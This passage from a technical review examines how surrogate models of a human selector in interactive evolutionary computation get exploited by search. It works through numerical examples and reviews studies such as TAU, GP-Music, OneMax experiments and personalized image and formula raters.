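where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for incorrect ones.

Small differences in spread can change n* greatly. For example, if good candidates in interactive evolution have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones have a mean of 0, the formula gives an n* of about 3,000 when the bad candidates' standard deviation is 1.25 and about 7 when it is 1.5. But given random pairs of one good and one bad candidate, the surrogate would rank the good one higher 73% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. An experimenter who measured only this accuracy could easily miss the difference between a surrogate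 that stays reliable over thousands of evaluations and one that fails within ten. The formula is an approximation, especially for small n, and doesn't give the exact peak.

### When a gene reaches its limit

Limits on the genes can also turn an improvement into a decline. For example, two genes, a and b, might each range from 0 to 1. The selector's true preference is 2a − b, but the surrogate wrongly scores designs as 2a + b. Search starts at a = b = 0 and follows the direction in which the surrogate's score rises fastest, so a increases twice as fast as b.

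When a reaches 1, b has reached 0.5. The score has risen from 0 to 2.5 and true preference from 0 to 1.5, because the benefit of raising a outweighs the harm from raising b. Now a can't go any higher, but search can still raise b to 1, which increases the score to 3 and lowers true preference to 1. The surrogate had the wrong weight for b from the beginning, but true preference didn't fall until a reached its limit.

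*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the same kind of explanation for reinforcement learning. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and rewards are linear functions of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid. Increasing an imperfect reward usually increases the true reward at first, but when the agent's behaviour reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

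In experiments on small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. This percentage depends on how the environments and rewards were generated, so it doesn't estimate how often surrogates of human selectors would fail. The experiments do show that a fall can happen with simple linear rewards and no heavy-tailed errors, but is far from inevitable.

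### Offline model-based optimization

The closest general theory comes from offline model-based optimization, which deals with designs that are expensive to test, such as proteins and materials. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the basic method. Start with a fixed dataset of designs xᵢ and their measured values yᵢ. Fit a model f to it, usually by minimizing the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Then take a design and repeatedly change it in the direction that increases f:

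x_new = x_old + η∇f(x_old)

The gradient ∇f gives the direction of steepest increase, and η sets the size of the step. An evolutionary algorithm can also increase f without using gradients. In either case, no one measures the real value of a new design until the search is over.

A surrogate that replaces the selector between rounds of questions has this problem, because its dataset is fixed until the next round. Kim and colleagues call exploitation in regions without data "objective hacking".

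A surrogate's errors are hard to avoid, partly because the best designs may lie where the dataset has few examples, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes. Search then has to leave the region the data covers well to find them. Search also keeps designs that the model overrates and passes over those it underrates, so even a model whose errors average zero will overrate the designs that search selects. Valid designs may also occupy only a small part of the design space. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023), overestimates then lead the optimizer to invalid designs with low real values.

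A typical synthetic benchmark in this field supplies 50,000 designs, according to Kim and colleagues. Interactive evolution has much less data, but the selector can judge the next batch in minutes, while a laboratory may need months.

Learning from comparisons removes only part of the difficulty. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) argues that a model can find the best design among candidates without predicting their values accurately, as long as it ranks them correctly. It reports better results than twenty existing methods across a range of tasks. This supports using comparators, but the ranking has to be correct among the candidates that search will reach. In the line-fitting example, the surrogate's ranking is correct up to x = 1 and completely wrong after that.

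### What different models predict far from their data

The straight line fails because it continues its slope forever. A Gaussian process instead estimates a new candidate's value from judged candidates, giving more influence to similar ones. Its prediction returns to a preset average when the new candidate is far from all the judged ones. A length scale sets how quickly a judged candidate's influence fades with distance.

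Radial basis function networks also work from distances to known candidates. Gabor and Altmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems*, used one whose prediction is

s(x) = Σ wᵢ (1 − exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²))

where dᵢ is the distance from x to judged candidate i, and σ is the average distance between the judged candidates. Far from the data every bracket is close to 1, so the prediction flattens out at the sum of the weights wᵢ. This sum needn't be anywhere near the average judgement.

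The table shows where search would end with each model, given only the two judgements from the line-fitting example and a range of 0 to 3 for x. The Gaussian processes use the average judgement, 0.375, as their preset value. One version of the radial basis network is trained on preferences, and search maximizes its predictions. The other is trained on costs, defined here as 1 − u, and search minimizes its predictions, as in Gabor and Altmann's tests. The table gives this version's score as 1 minus the predicted cost.

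| Surrogate | Final x | Surrogate score | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 4.5 | −3 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 2 | 2.25 | 2.21 | −0.56 |
| Radial basis network, maximizing preference | 3 | 1.91 | −3 |
| Radial basis network, minimizing cost | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The Gaussian process with the short length scale leads search to a design better than either of the judged ones. With the longer length scale, its predictions follow the upward trend for too long before returning to the average, so search stops at a false optimum. A surrogate that levels off is safe only if it levels off at a low enough score, as the two radial basis networks show. They differ only in whether they learn preferences or costs. The preference network levels off at 1.91, higher than any real design scores, so search leaves the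 data. The cost network predicts a cost of 3.18 far from the data, more than three times the worst cost it has seen, so search stays near the data, though it ends at a slightly worse design than the one at x = 0.5.

Many neural networks extrapolate more like the straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, soon become linear outside the range of their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a case in which the predictions of a network built from GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides of the data, though one might expect them to level off on one side. Older networks with sigmoid units do level off, because each unit's output has upper and lower limits, but training doesn't ensure that they level off at a low score.

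### Whether search can be too weak to do harm

One could argue that search in interactive evolution never gets far enough to find a surrogate's serious errors, because populations are often small, runs are often short, and encodings may allow only a narrow class of designs. The noisy-score example with anomalies gives this argument some support, since true preference was still rising at 100 candidates. So does the line-fitting example, where a search that stops near x = 1 gives an excellent result.

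However, the number of evaluations is a poor guide to how far a search will go. Suppose the designs in the line-fitting example start out normally distributed around x = 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the program draws 1,875 designs and keeps the highest-scoring one, it gets x ≈ 1.1 and a true preference of 0.99. The program could instead use the same number of evaluations on 25 generations of 75 designs, choosing parents by tournaments of two. On average, the winner of a tournament is 0.56 standard deviations above the population's mean. If mutation keeps the spread at 0.25, the population moves up by 0.14 each generation and ends near x = 3.8, where true preference is about −6.7.

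If smaller mutations keep the spread at 0.05, the same 25 generations end at x ≈ 0.96, almost exactly the best design. The same population size and number of generations can therefore give a nearly perfect result or a very poor one, depending on the size of the mutations. TAU's crowding would slow the movement by an amount that depends on the problem. Small changes also add up in an encoding with many genes. Changing each of 100 genes by 0.1 moves a design a distance of 1 from where it started.

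A narrow encoding helps if it leaves out the region where the surrogate is badly wrong. In the line-fitting example, limiting x to between 0 and 1 would solve the problem, because the surrogate's maximum would then be the true one. Limiting x to between 0 and 2 would still leave the selector with a true preference of 0, which is worse than the 0.75 the selector had already found. To choose the right limit, the designer would have to know roughly where the selector's preference peaks, which is part of what the surrogate is supposed to learn.

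Gabor and Altmann used mathematical functions in place of a user to test the effect of search length. They ran between 1 and 64 cycles of optimization before each new set of suggestions, and concluded that shorter runs reduced the risk of false optima. But longer runs sometimes gave better results, such as when a quadratic surrogate closely matched the function's shape. Their tests used only two dimensions, so they don't show how long a search can safely run on a surrogate with many genes.

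Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping early, given a limit on how far the imperfect reward could differ from the true one. The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in their experiments. However, it often stopped while the true reward was still rising, so it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

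## Experiments with simulated users

When the selector is a simulated user, the surrogate still learns only from the user's picks, but the experimenter can apply the user's scoring rule to any candidate, including the thousands that are never shown. The experimenter can therefore measure true preference throughout a search that would be too long for a real person to judge. They can also repeat a run hundreds of times, freeze the surrogate, or make the search ten times longer. This design is better suited to detecting overoptimization than any other in interactive evolution, and researchers have since used a simulated "gold" judge to study reward models in a similar way. In interactive evolution, though, researchers have mostly used simulated users to measure how many judgements a surrogate saves.

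### Drawing a square

Hornby and Bongard tested TAU with a simulated user that wanted either an equilateral triangle or a square. For the square, a drawing's score is a product of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

S = gap × lengths × angles

The gap part is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between the two loose ends to the total length of the line. For the lengths part, the program takes each segment's length and the average segment length, divides the smaller by the larger, and multiplies the four results. For the angles part, it multiplies together the values of 90/(90 + d) for the three turns, where d is how many degrees a turn differs from a right angle. All three turns have to go the same way.

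Because the parts are multiplied together, small errors lower the score a lot. If all the sides are equal but each turn is 80° instead of 90°, the lengths part is 1, the angles part is 0.73 and the gap part is 0.87, for a score of 0.63. With turns of 85° the score is about 0.80. A score of 0.99 requires turns within about a fifth of a degree of 90°.

The simulated user requests screens of random drawings until a drawing scores above 0.25. It then selects the best drawing, plus the next two if their scores are within 10% of the best. If the screen bred from these selections contains a better drawing than the previous screen did, it selects again in the same way. If not, it requests another screen bred from the same selections, and after three failed attempts it goes back a generation.

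Hornby and Bongard ran 250 trials for each combination of task, grid size and system. The systems were TAU with a comparator, TAU with a fitness predictor, and interactive evolution without a surrogate. The table gives the results for the square task with a grid of 3 × 5 drawings. Each cell shows the share of trials that reached a given percentage of the maximum score and, in brackets, the average number of rounds they took.

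| Percentage of maximum score | No surrogate | Fitness predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 89.6% (32) | 87.6% (31) | 96.8% (16) |
| 90 | 72.8% (47) | 80.8% (36) | 96.8% (19) |
| 95 | 44.0% (63) | 70.4% (43) | 96.4% (23) |
| 98 | 11.2% (74) | 54.0% (46) | 90.4% (25) |
| 99 | 2.8% (69) | 45.6% (46) | 83.6% (25) |
| 100 | 0.8% (74) | 32.8% (42) | 75.6% (22) |

The comparator did best at every threshold. It reached the maximum in 189 runs, compared with 82 for the fitness predictor and 2 without a surrogate. The triangle was easier, and every run of every system reached 95%. The comparator again reached the maximum most often, in 90.8% of runs, compared with 73.2% for the fitness predictor and 1.2% without a surrogate.

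Most of the difference is in the last few percent, where a person would struggle to see any improvement. Nobody picking drawings from a grid can tell a turn of 89.8° from a right angle. The comparator's lead is much smaller at a score of 0.80, which is closer to a fault that people would notice, though it still needed only half as many rounds. The fitness predictor did slightly worse than no surrogate, with 219 successful runs against 224. That difference could easily be chance, so this surrogate probably didn't affect whether a run produced a roughly square drawing.

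The averages in brackets also need care, because they leave out the runs that failed, which tend to be the slow ones. Only this omission can explain why the comparator's average falls from 25 rounds at 99% to 22 at 100%, since no run can reach the maximum before it reaches 99%. The average of 74 rounds without a surrogate comes from just two runs.

These results show that a search can use a surrogate heavily and still end well. At 1,875 designs a round, the comparator evaluated about 42,000 designs in an average run that reached the maximum, while the simulated user saw 336. Three-quarters of the runs reached the best possible drawing, even if the search was exploiting the comparator's errors.

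The failures are harder to interpret. The fitness predictor failed to reach 80% of the maximum score in 31 runs, and its success rate had begun to drop at around 35%. It may have led search to false optima, or it may never have learned to recognize a square. Ordinary interactive evolution also failed to reach 80% in 26 runs, so some failures were probably not caused by a surrogate. The predictor's own scores in the failed runs would help to distinguish these explanations, but Hornby and Bongard reported only the true scores.

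### Judgements saved on OneMax

According to the University of Illinois patent, the active interactive genetic algorithm can need 3 to 7 times fewer evaluations than ordinary interactive evolution. The test it describes used a real person instead of a simulated user, but the problem was OneMax, where the true score is the number of ones in the string. The person had no experience of evolutionary methods and didn't know what the problem was. They completed ten runs at each of eight string lengths, from 4 to 32 bits.

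The inventors compared these runs with a theoretical baseline, calculated from formulas for how large a population a simple genetic algorithm needs and how many generations it takes to converge. Nobody measured how many judgements the same person would have made without the surrogate. The claimed saving therefore depends on the surrogate, the formulas, and one person's patience and accuracy. *Graph-theoretic measure for active iGAs* (2008) repeats the upper figure of seven, but says there was still little principled understanding of what makes a preference graph a good model of a user.

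OneMax also gives search little to exploit. The true score and the surrogate are both linear, so the only harmful mistake is a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose that for a string of 32 bits the surrogate has 28 large weights with the correct sign and four small ones with the wrong sign. The bits with large weights decide most comparisons, so they settle first. The other four are then still about half ones, so the string has about 30 ones. Further search sets those four bits to zero and leaves 28. The true score has fallen by only about two from its peak and is still far above the average of 16 for a random string.

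Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, used OneMax with 100 bits and a simulated user that picks the string with the most ones. Their system keeps a population of 100 and shows nine strings at a time. It doesn't train a model. It scores every other string by its similarity to the latest pick:

s(x) = 100 − (number of bits in which x differs from the pick)

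After 20 picks, this did about as well as ordinary interactive evolution in which the user judges all ten members of a population for 20 generations. Quiroz and colleagues count this as a tenfold saving, since the user makes 20 picks instead of 200 judgements. But each pick requires looking at nine strings, so the user still sees 180 candidates instead of 200. The method therefore reduces fatigue substantially only if the fatigue comes from giving ratings rather than from looking at candidates.

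### More generations between picks

The pick itself is a false optimum of this similarity score. If the pick has 55 ones, it scores 100, while the ideal string of all ones differs from it in 45 places and scores only 55. Quiroz and colleagues recognized this and tested how long the system can keep evolving on one pick before it needs another. Every run ended after 20 picks, with 1 to 20 generations between picks.

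The table shows the average number of ones in the final pick over 30 runs, with the nine highest-scoring strings on display. In the third column, the simulated user also picks the worst string, and candidates gain points for differing from it. In the last column, the simulated user picks only the best string but misjudges each count of ones by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.

| Generations between picks | Best only | Best and worst | Best only, with noise |
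|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 67.0 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 64.6 |
| 20 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 64.4 |

All three columns peak at five generations and then fall. This is the closest to overoptimization of the results with simulated users covered here. More search between judgements helps at first, because it gives each pick time to change a large population, but then it makes the results worse. The fall is steepest in the "best and worst" column, where it appeared with all four methods that Quiroz and colleagues tried for choosing which strings to display.

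The scoring rule may explain why. Where the best and worst picks have different bits, a candidate gets two points for matching the best pick and none otherwise. Where they have the same bit, the candidate gets one point whichever bit it has. As the population becomes more uniform, the two picks agree on more bits, and keeping the bits the search has already found at those positions doesn't raise a candidate's score.

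There are good reasons not to call this decline overoptimization. Each row of the table is a separate set of runs and shows only their final results, so a run that finished at 70 may have been stuck there for a long time without ever reaching 76. Quiroz and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which the population converges too early and leaves little variety for later picks. The decline also largely disappeared when the user picked only the best string and the display was more varied. With nine strings chosen to be as different as possible, the average was still rising at 20 generations, when it reached 79.0.

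Noise makes long gaps less useful. With a standard deviation of 5, the runs ended between about 60 and 65 whatever the gap. Random strings average 50, so the picks still helped, but only slightly. A varied display helped here too, raising the average from 64.6 to 72.7 with the smaller amount of noise and ten generations between picks. If the display contains only the top scorers, one bad pick fills the next screen with similar strings, and the user has nothing better to choose.

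### Mathematical functions in place of a user

Gabor and Altmann used three standard test functions (Bohachevsky, Ackley and Schwefel) to simulate the user of a recommender system. They varied the length of the search and also tested a version without evolution, in which the surrogate only picked the most promising items from a random pool, as Takagi's filter does.

The better version depended on the function. On Bohachevsky and Ackley, evolving on the surrogate clearly beat filtering, and on Bohachevsky the quadratic surrogate benefited from long runs. On Schwefel, which has pronounced local optima, the best setting used only one cycle of optimization, and filtering did slightly better than that. The right amount of search therefore ranged from a lot to almost none, and a designer who doesn't know the shape of a person's taste can't tell in advance which case applies. Suggesting more items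 at once generally helped, particularly with short runs, because more varied suggestions made the surrogate less likely to settle on a false optimum.

*Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (Hanawa, Harada and Miura, 2025) again uses mathematical functions as objectives, with no connection to human taste. Its advantage is that it controls the surrogate's accuracy directly. An artificial surrogate compares the true values of two candidates and then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. At an accuracy of 0.9, it is wrong in one comparison out of ten, and at 0.5 it is no better than chance.

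One of their strategies resembles TAU. A population of 40 evolves for 30 generations on the surrogate alone, producing about 1,200 new candidates, and then the program measures the true value of the one that looks best. With a surrogate accuracy of 0.5, this strategy did worse than using no surrogate on five of the six functions in 30 dimensions. A more cautious strategy, which measures the true values of the top half of the candidates in every generation, did better at that accuracy. But at accuracies of 0.57 and above, Hanawa and colleagues recommend the first strategy. On five of the six functions, an accuracy of 0.9 gave a better result than a perfect surrogate, which they attribute to errors keeping the population varied.

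A surrogate that is right 57% of the time isn't hard to build, but it may do worse in interactive evolution than this experiment suggests, because the errors here are of the least harmful kind. Search can exploit only errors that consistently favor the same designs, and there are none here because the program decides at random whether to reverse each comparison. At an accuracy of 0.9, a bad design has a one in ten chance of beating a better one, and a one in a thousand chance of doing it three times in a row. A trained surrogate that overrates the same design will probably make the same mistake all three times, and will make it about the design's offspring too. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that real surrogates are more accurate in some regions than in others and that their accuracy changes during a run.

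### Why success with regular refreshes isn't enough

The table lists who played the selector in each study, when new judgements changed the surrogate, and how the researchers reported success.

| Study | Selector | When the surrogate changed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornby and Bongard | Program with a target shape | After each submitted selection | Share of runs that ever reached a mark |
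| University of Illinois | One person on OneMax | After each round of comparisons | Judgements needed |
| Quiroz and colleagues | Program that counts ones | At each pick, every 1 to 20 generations | Score of the final pick |
| Gabor and Altmann | Three test functions | After each set of suggestions | Best item found so far |
| Hanawa and colleagues | Six test functions | Never trained; fixed accuracy | Best solution found so far |

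None of these studies plotted surrogate score against true score as search went deeper. Every surrogate that learned or took its score from choices received new judgements during the run. The artificial surrogate of Hanawa and colleagues did not change during the run, but it had no lasting errors for search to exploit.

The chair-leg example shows how much difference a refresh can make. True preference is 2x − x², and the selector has judged designs at x = 0 and x = 0.5. Suppose that each round, search moves x by 0.5 in the direction that raises the surrogate score, and the program then refits its straight line to the two latest judgements. Search first moves to x = 1, where true preference is 1. The new line still slopes upwards, so search continues to x = 1.5, where true preference drops to 0.75. The next line slopes downwards, so search turns back. After that, x stays between 0.5 and 1.5,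 and true preference never falls below 0.75.

If the original line is never refreshed, five moves of the same size take x to 3, where true preference is −3. The surrogate is a straight line in both cases, so it can't represent a peak in either. The refreshed one works because the selector corrects it after every short move. TAU's success with a new set of choices every 25 generations is therefore evidence about the whole loop, but it is little evidence of how the same comparator would perform over 2,500 generations without new choices.

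The usual measures of success would also hide the problem. Both of these runs pass through x = 1, so a table of the best design found would show the same result for both. Three of the five studies report the best score so far, which can never go down, so they couldn't have shown a decline in true preference even if one had happened. The simulated user in Hornby and Bongard's tests further guards against a decline because it doesn't continue from a screen that is worse than the last one.

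The missing test would not have been difficult to run. Hornby and Bongard could have frozen the comparator after ten rounds, let the population evolve for another 2,500 generations, and applied their scoring rule to it every 25 generations. The surrogate score could have been the share of a fixed set of drawings that each new drawing beats.

### Where a simulated user differs from a person

A simulated user's choices are usually much more consistent than a person's. Hornby and Bongard's simulated user always selects the highest-scoring drawings on the screen, so every preference in TAU's graph is correct, and so are those TAU derives from them by transitivity. This favours the comparator, which trains on all of them.

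The program doesn't tire either. Runs that reached 95% on the square without a surrogate took 63 rounds on average, or more than 900 drawings. Even the comparator needed 23 rounds, more than the 10 or 20 generations Takagi gave as the usual human limit. The triangle is more realistic, since the comparator reached 95% in about six rounds. Gabor and Altmann's system could need up to 1,000 judgements, which they admit is a lot to ask of one person.

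Of the simulated users described here, only the one in Quiroz and colleagues' tests made mistakes, and its mistakes were independent from one pick to the next. A tired person's errors get worse over the session, and a person whose taste is changing systematically contradicts their earlier choices. Gabor and Altmann suggested future tests with a target that moves during the run. Differences between people also matter, and they caused the micromachine models in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* to fail.

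The most serious limit on detecting exploitation in this test is that TAU's features contain all the information needed to compute the true score. Hornby and Bongard point out that these features differ from the ones in the scoring rule, but the difference makes the test less realistic than it might seem. Seven of TAU's nine features for the square, the relative lengths and the turns, completely determine the score, and even the gap between the loose ends follows from them. The other two, the drawing's size and orientation, do not affect the score. A person might also dislike a square that is tiny, tilted or too close to the edge of the screen. TAU has no feature for a drawing's position on the screen, so it could never learn the last of these dislikes, and search could push every drawing to the edge without changing the surrogate's score.

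## Studies with real users

Studies with real users can reveal dislikes that the surrogate has no features for, but every measurement of true preference takes up someone's time. To show exploitation, researchers have to check that the surrogate predicts the selector's judgement of ordinary candidates, run a search on the surrogate, and ask the selector to judge what the search found. Several of the early surrogates failed the first check, so their results provide little evidence about exploitation.

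### Early networks for pictures and jazz

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried to automate the kind of image breeding that Sims had introduced. They trained neural networks with five architectures on images from interactive sessions to learn the user's preferences and then evolve images similar to those the user had bred.

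According to Machado, Romero and Manaris, in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, the networks fitted their training images but didn't generalize. The best network had an error of 0.2 on test images, compared with 0.24 for a program that assigned random scores with the same distribution as the training scores.

Random scores are an easy baseline to beat, so even this comparison may overstate the network's accuracy. Giving every image the average score would be just as simple and more accurate, because the spread of the random scores would not add to the error. The error would then be about 0.17 if the two figures are root mean square errors, or 0.12 if they are mean squared errors. The best network did worse than this in both cases. It may still have ranked some images correctly, since a network can get the order right and the scale wrong, but that is a weak basis for a long search.

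Machado and colleagues say this kind of training is hard because people don't rate images consistently and the rated images don't represent everything the program can draw. They also expected that a network that did reproduce the user's ratings would mostly lead evolution back to images like those from the interactive sessions, which is almost the opposite of exploitation. Search stays near the training data if the network rates unfamiliar images low, but it is likely to find any that the network rates very high.

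Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, tried to speed up judging in GenJam, Biles's program for improvising jazz solos. Judging is slow because a listener, whom Biles calls the mentor, has to hear every musical idea in real time. They trained a neural network on ideas that mentors had already rated, using cascade correlation, a method that adds hidden units one at a time. They reported that the approach failed.

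The ratings would have been difficult to learn from. Biles explains in *Life with GenJam* that the mentor types "g" for good or "b" for bad while the music plays. Each keystroke adds or subtracts one point for the current bar and for the four-bar phrase that contains it. Some mentors tap on every beat and others only once in several bars. Evolution still works because selection only requires the points to differ in the right direction, whether by one or by 30. But a network that learns to predict the points would treat a frequent tapper's 30 as far better than a sparing tapper's 1, even if both mentors liked the music equally.

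The same bar can also sound different each time, because GenJam stores notes as positions in a scale and the current chord determines the scale. Eight years later, in the tutorial *Evolutionary Music*, Biles (2004) wrote that neural networks seldom work as musical fitness functions because they ignore context, seldom generalize, and use features that miss the essence of the music. By then he had built a version of GenJam that needed no mentor. It starts from existing jazz phrases and recombines them carefully enough that he saw no need for a fitness function.

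*Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) returned to GenJam's design with recurrent networks, which process a melody note by note and so can use some context. The comparison with human participants was more encouraging, as the networks could fill the mentor's role, though they still had many weaknesses.

### A long run on a trained music rater

GP-Music, which evolves short melodies, came closer to testing exploitation. In *GP Music System Page*, Johanson dates the first version to 1997, when he was a master's student at the University of Birmingham. The system's genotypes are trees that combine notes and rests using functions that, for example, play a sequence twice, reverse it or shift its pitch.

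In *GP-Music*, Johanson and Poli (1998) had a user rate 20 melodies per generation for 10 generations. They then trained a neural network on a user's ratings and let it replace the user in runs of up to 50 generations with 500 melodies each. The longest runs involved 25,000 evaluations, compared with 200 ratings in an interactive run. The best melodies from the automatic runs were pleasant but generally not as nice as those from the interactive runs.

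In *GP-Music*, a later seminar talk about the system, Arnold reports that the user rated 200 melodies on a scale from 1 to 100. The network trained on half of them and had a mean error of 7.16 on the other half, which counted as a success. The automatic runs then gave mixed results, and longer runs weren't consistently better.

The search results were disappointing even though the network was accurate on held-out melodies, which suggests exploitation, but the test may have overstated that accuracy. Arnold reports that evolution copied 70% of each new generation unchanged from the previous one. Over ten generations of 20, the 200 ratings therefore cover only about 74 different melodies (the first 20, plus six new ones in each of the nine later generations). If the split was random, many melodies in the test half were also in the training half.

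It's also unclear how good an error of 7.16 is. The ratings may have been close together, especially if the melodies became more alike during the session. If the ratings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9 points, predicting the average rating for every melody would give a mean absolute error of about 7.2.

Even without exploitation, an inaccurate surrogate can give worse results than a person, despite scoring many more candidates. In the earlier example with normally distributed noise, suppose the errors are three times as large as the differences in true preference. The best-scoring of 25,000 candidates then has an average true preference of about 1.3, while a person who judged just 200 candidates without error would find one at about 2.7.

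Noise alone explains GP-Music's results about as well as exploitation does. To tell the two apart, the user could have rated the best melody after 5, 10, 20 and 50 generations of the same run. The ratings should improve slowly if noise were the only problem, but rise and then fall if the search were exploiting the model. Arnold's observation about longer runs counts slightly against steady improvement, but it could equally mean that quality levelled off.

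Biles remarked that networks trained on GP-Music's direct ratings "worked less badly" than those based on pairwise comparisons. Hornby and Bongard found the reverse, with their comparator outperforming their fitness predictor. The difference may come from how GP-Music processed the comparisons. According to Arnold, the program converted them into scores from 1 to 100. A network that learns from those scores also has to fit any arbitrary gaps between scores that the conversion created.

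### Different users and changing users

A surrogate can pass a test on held-out data and still do badly for the next person who uses it. In the micromachine study, *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, this happened to the machine-learning surrogates, which were nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a boosted version of the tree and a support vector machine.

Suppose eight of the ten people who supply the training data prefer symmetrical designs and two prefer asymmetrical ones. A surrogate that always favours symmetry is right about 80% of the time on held-out data from the same ten people, but wrong almost every time for a new user who shares the minority's taste. From the first generation, search would produce designs this user dislikes, and more search would make them more symmetrical. The surrogate therefore has to be tested on held-out judgements from the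 selector it will replace.

The study's four fuzzy rules did better, perhaps because rules this simple can't closely fit the details of one group's scores. The reported saving in effort was calculated from the rules' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether users would like designs evolved using the predicted scores.

A surrogate can also go out of date because the selector's preferences have changed. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues tested this with strategy game maps in *Adaptive Game Level Creation through Rank-based Interactive Evolution*. They used artificial selectors and note that a test with people is still necessary. But experimenters can change an artificial selector's preferences at a known moment, which is hard to do with a person's.

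Each map has two bases, ten resources and ten impassable regions, all coded in 74 numbers. The surrogate score is a weighted sum of ten measures, such as the distance between the bases. The user ranks eight maps, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce

C = Σ max(0, 0.1 − s(a) + s(b))

over all pairs in which the user ranked a above b. A pair stops contributing once a leads by 0.1, so training has no reason to widen the gap further. The program then evolves 100 maps for 10 generations and asks for another ranking, ten times in all.

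One artificial user wanted the bases far apart for the first five rounds, then switched to wanting resources near both bases. The two aims conflict because bases that are far apart can't both be close to all the resources. The table shows how many of 20 runs reached at least 90% of the best score that a search with full knowledge of the user's criteria could find.

| Method | Always wanted nearby resources | Switched after five rounds |
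|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on rankings | 20 | 8 |
| Surrogate trained on a single favourite | 20 | 2 |
| Interactive evolution without a trained surrogate | 6 | 1 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the user who switched, since they had only five rounds left to pursue the new aim. Still, the surrogate trained on rankings adapted better than the one trained on favourites, probably because a ranking of eight maps gives much more information per round. Without a trained surrogate, the population had already converged on maps with distant bases, so few of the maps on screen suited the new aim.

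The user's satisfaction rises for five rounds and then drops sharply. The surrogate may have been right about the user's original taste throughout, but an observer who saw only the satisfaction could not tell this drop from overoptimization. As in Hornby and Bongard's tests, the surrogate's features covered everything the artificial users cared about, which may not be true of a real player.

### One artist's taste in images

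A surrogate can learn one person's taste in images quite well, at least when that person rates far more images than most users would. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (McCormack and Lomas, 2020) used 1,774 images that Lomas, an artist, had made with his own software, which grows shapes from simulated cells and is controlled by twelve numbers. Over several weeks, Lomas scored the images from 0 to 10 and sorted them into categories such as "brain", "balloon" and "mess".

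McCormack and Lomas retrained ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify photographs, on 1,421 of the images. On the other 353, it predicted Lomas's category correctly 87.0% of the time and predicted his scores with a root mean square error of 0.716. Its accuracy was over 97% for the more confident half of its predictions, but only 67.6% for the least confident quarter.

Some of these images were very easy, since the full set includes 251 empty ones that scored 0. If the test images had the same share of empty ones and the network got all of those right, it would still have been right about 85% of the time on the rest, with a score error of about 0.77. So the empty images explain only a little of its success.

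When Lomas sorted 100 of the images again without seeing their labels, he agreed with his earlier choices 97% of the time. This suggests that his categories hadn't changed much, though he may have been less consistent about how much he liked each image.

The early failures with images therefore don't show that a network can't learn personal taste. Lomas gave far more ratings than a typical session yields, and the network could recognize many visual features before it was trained on his ratings. It is hard to tell from one artist which advantage mattered more.

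McCormack and Lomas also trained a smaller network that predicts Lomas's judgement directly from the twelve numbers. Its category accuracy was 68.3% and its score error was 1.88, more than two and a half times that of the image network. Growing each form to produce an image is slow, so a search over thousands of candidates would probably use the smaller network despite its lower accuracy. Small changes in the twelve numbers can also produce very different forms, so the network may make many isolated errors that search could find.

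One of their proposals is to use the image network's predictions as extra training data for the smaller network. This would provide many more examples without further work from the artist. But if the image network overrates a certain kind of form, the smaller network will learn to overrate it too, and comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

They used the smaller network to draw maps of the design space that show which category it predicts at each point, so that Lomas can decide where to explore. They suggest that a network of this kind could also serve as the fitness function for ordinary evolution, but their accuracy figures come from images that Lomas made while he was directing the process himself. Those figures may not hold for the images that evolution would reach. In the chair-leg example, the straight line was almost perfect on ordinary designs and badly wrong on the ones that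 search reached. Lomas's surrogate passed the first check for exploitation, and the natural next step would be to evolve several hundred generations on it and have him score the results.

### Sixty-one students and their formulas

In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate for each user, used it to evolve formulas, and had the same users judge the results. The formulas predict house values in Boston or credit approval in Germany. A useful formula should be accurate and easy to understand, but people may disagree about what makes it so.

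The experiment involved 61 engineering students, who completed 94 runs, 49 on housing and 45 on credit. During a run, the student repeatedly saw two formulas and clicked on the more interpretable one. A neural network learned from these clicks. Its six inputs were the formula's size, the number of operations, the number of non-arithmetic operations, the longest chain of those, the number of constants and the number of different variables.

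For each pair of formulas a and b, training minimized

L = l × (s(a) − s(b))

where l is −1 if the student preferred a and 1 if they preferred b. Unlike the loss that Liapis and colleagues used, this one keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the network's output range, from −1 to 1, puts a limit on it.

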